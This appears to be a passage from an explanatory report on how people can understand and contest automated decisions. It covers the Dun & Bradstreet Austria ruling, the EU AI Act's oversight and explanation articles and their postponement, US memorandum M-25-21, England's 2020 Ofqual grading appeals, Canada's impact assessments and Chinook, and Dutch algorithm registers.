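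In February 2025 the Court ruled on explanations in a case involving the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be, although Pamuk's child welfare example shows how such explanations can pressure people. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

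Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time or protection from blame, though "support" could cover both, and neither requires organisations to show that their overseers catch errors.

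These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as education, migration and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Systems already in use by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities will eventually have to comply. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment only bought time.

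Article 86 of the Act gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in it and of its main elements. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it is not in the sections that Legal 500 lists as postponed. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in one of those sections, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

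In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced its memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21. Under the new memorandum, federal agencies had a year to make their "high-impact" AI meet minimum practices or stop using it, unless an official granted a waiver. The practices include testing before use, training for operators, human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. M-25-21 dropped the earlier requirement to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and people who do not know that software was involved are less likely to challenge the decision.

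Most of these rules concern decisions about individuals, so they would probably give little help to families who objected to a computed school timetable like Boston's, which set hours for whole schools.

### Contesting a decision

An agency reviews its own decisions, usually before they take effect. The person affected contests a decision afterwards, and can bring facts that the agency lacks or argue that the rule itself is wrong. Article 22 of the GDPR lists human intervention and the right to contest separately, and an agency can offer one without the other. A welfare officer might approve a flag on a claimant's bank deposit after careful review, and the claimant could still need a way to show that the money was an insurance payout.

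Contesting decisions cannot replace reviewing them, because many people never appeal. Green notes that the burden falls on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to act. If the officer confirmed all 40 mistaken flags and ten of those families appealed, even a perfect appeals process would leave 30 families without their money.

A challenge must also be able to correct the rule and not just the outcome, as Abiri requires of a second look. Otherwise, an appeal can succeed only when the agency has misapplied its own rule.

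England's 2020 exam grades show how much that power matters. The exam regulator, Ofqual, consulted the public in April, before it had settled on its model, and received more than 12,000 responses. People could comment on principles, such as how far to rely on a school's past results, but nobody could yet see which students would be disadvantaged. Students could not appeal their own grades, and schools could appeal mainly if they or the exam board had used the wrong data or made a procedural error. Nobody could appeal against a teacher's ranking of the students. Shortly before results day, Ofqual also allowed appeals from schools whose past results were a poor guide to that year's group.

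A strong student at a school with ordinary results therefore had few grounds for appeal, because the model had worked as Ofqual intended. Teachers had estimated grades and ranked students beforehand, but they could not correct the model's grades. Ofqual published the A-level results on 13 August. Four days later, after protests, it and the government let students have their teachers' estimates wherever these were higher, which meant abandoning the aim of keeping grades in line with past years. A wider right of appeal might have helped many students, but individual appeals could not have quickly settled a complaint about the rule that thousands of them shared.

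### What people can learn from official disclosures

Governments increasingly publish information about their algorithms so that outsiders can check them. Canada requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose weighted answers place a system on one of four levels, which determines its safeguards. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents stressed transparency and procedural safeguards, but applicants could not tell from them how officers had reached a decision, so they compared cases and guessed at the criteria. The researchers also found that the assessment did not adequately capture the harm of long waits, and that applicants' experiences depended on their place in the international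 system of travel rights, although the procedure was officially uniform.

People who post about visas online may be unusually anxious or unlucky, and their posts cannot show whether the software caused a particular delay. But the posts are good evidence of what applicants can and cannot find out. Canadian immigration lawyers have made a related complaint about Chinook, a separate tool that condenses visa files for officers. They said some officers relied on the summaries and gave generic reasons for refusal that had little to do with the evidence submitted. The immigration department replies that Chinook is an Excel-based tool and makes no decisions. The lawyers and the department may both be right, because an officer can make every decision and still miss whatever the summary leaves out.

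In the Netherlands, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* tested how much a city's public register of algorithms revealed about Avola, a system that applies welfare law to applicants' circumstances. Caseworkers make the final decision, and the register describes their role and the complaints procedure. Eight people from the city staff, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices mapped how the system worked in practice. They identified dangers that the register alone could not have revealed, including wrongful refusals that applicants would be unable to contest. The study was too small to show how often these problems occur.

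Algorithm registers may be more useful to people who act for applicants than to applicants. Auditors in Rotterdam found it unclear whom their city's register was meant to inform. A Dutch municipal ombudsman investigates on behalf of residents under a mandate from the city council, and the city has to cooperate. An ombudsman who receives 20 complaints about the same welfare rule can ask the city to justify it.
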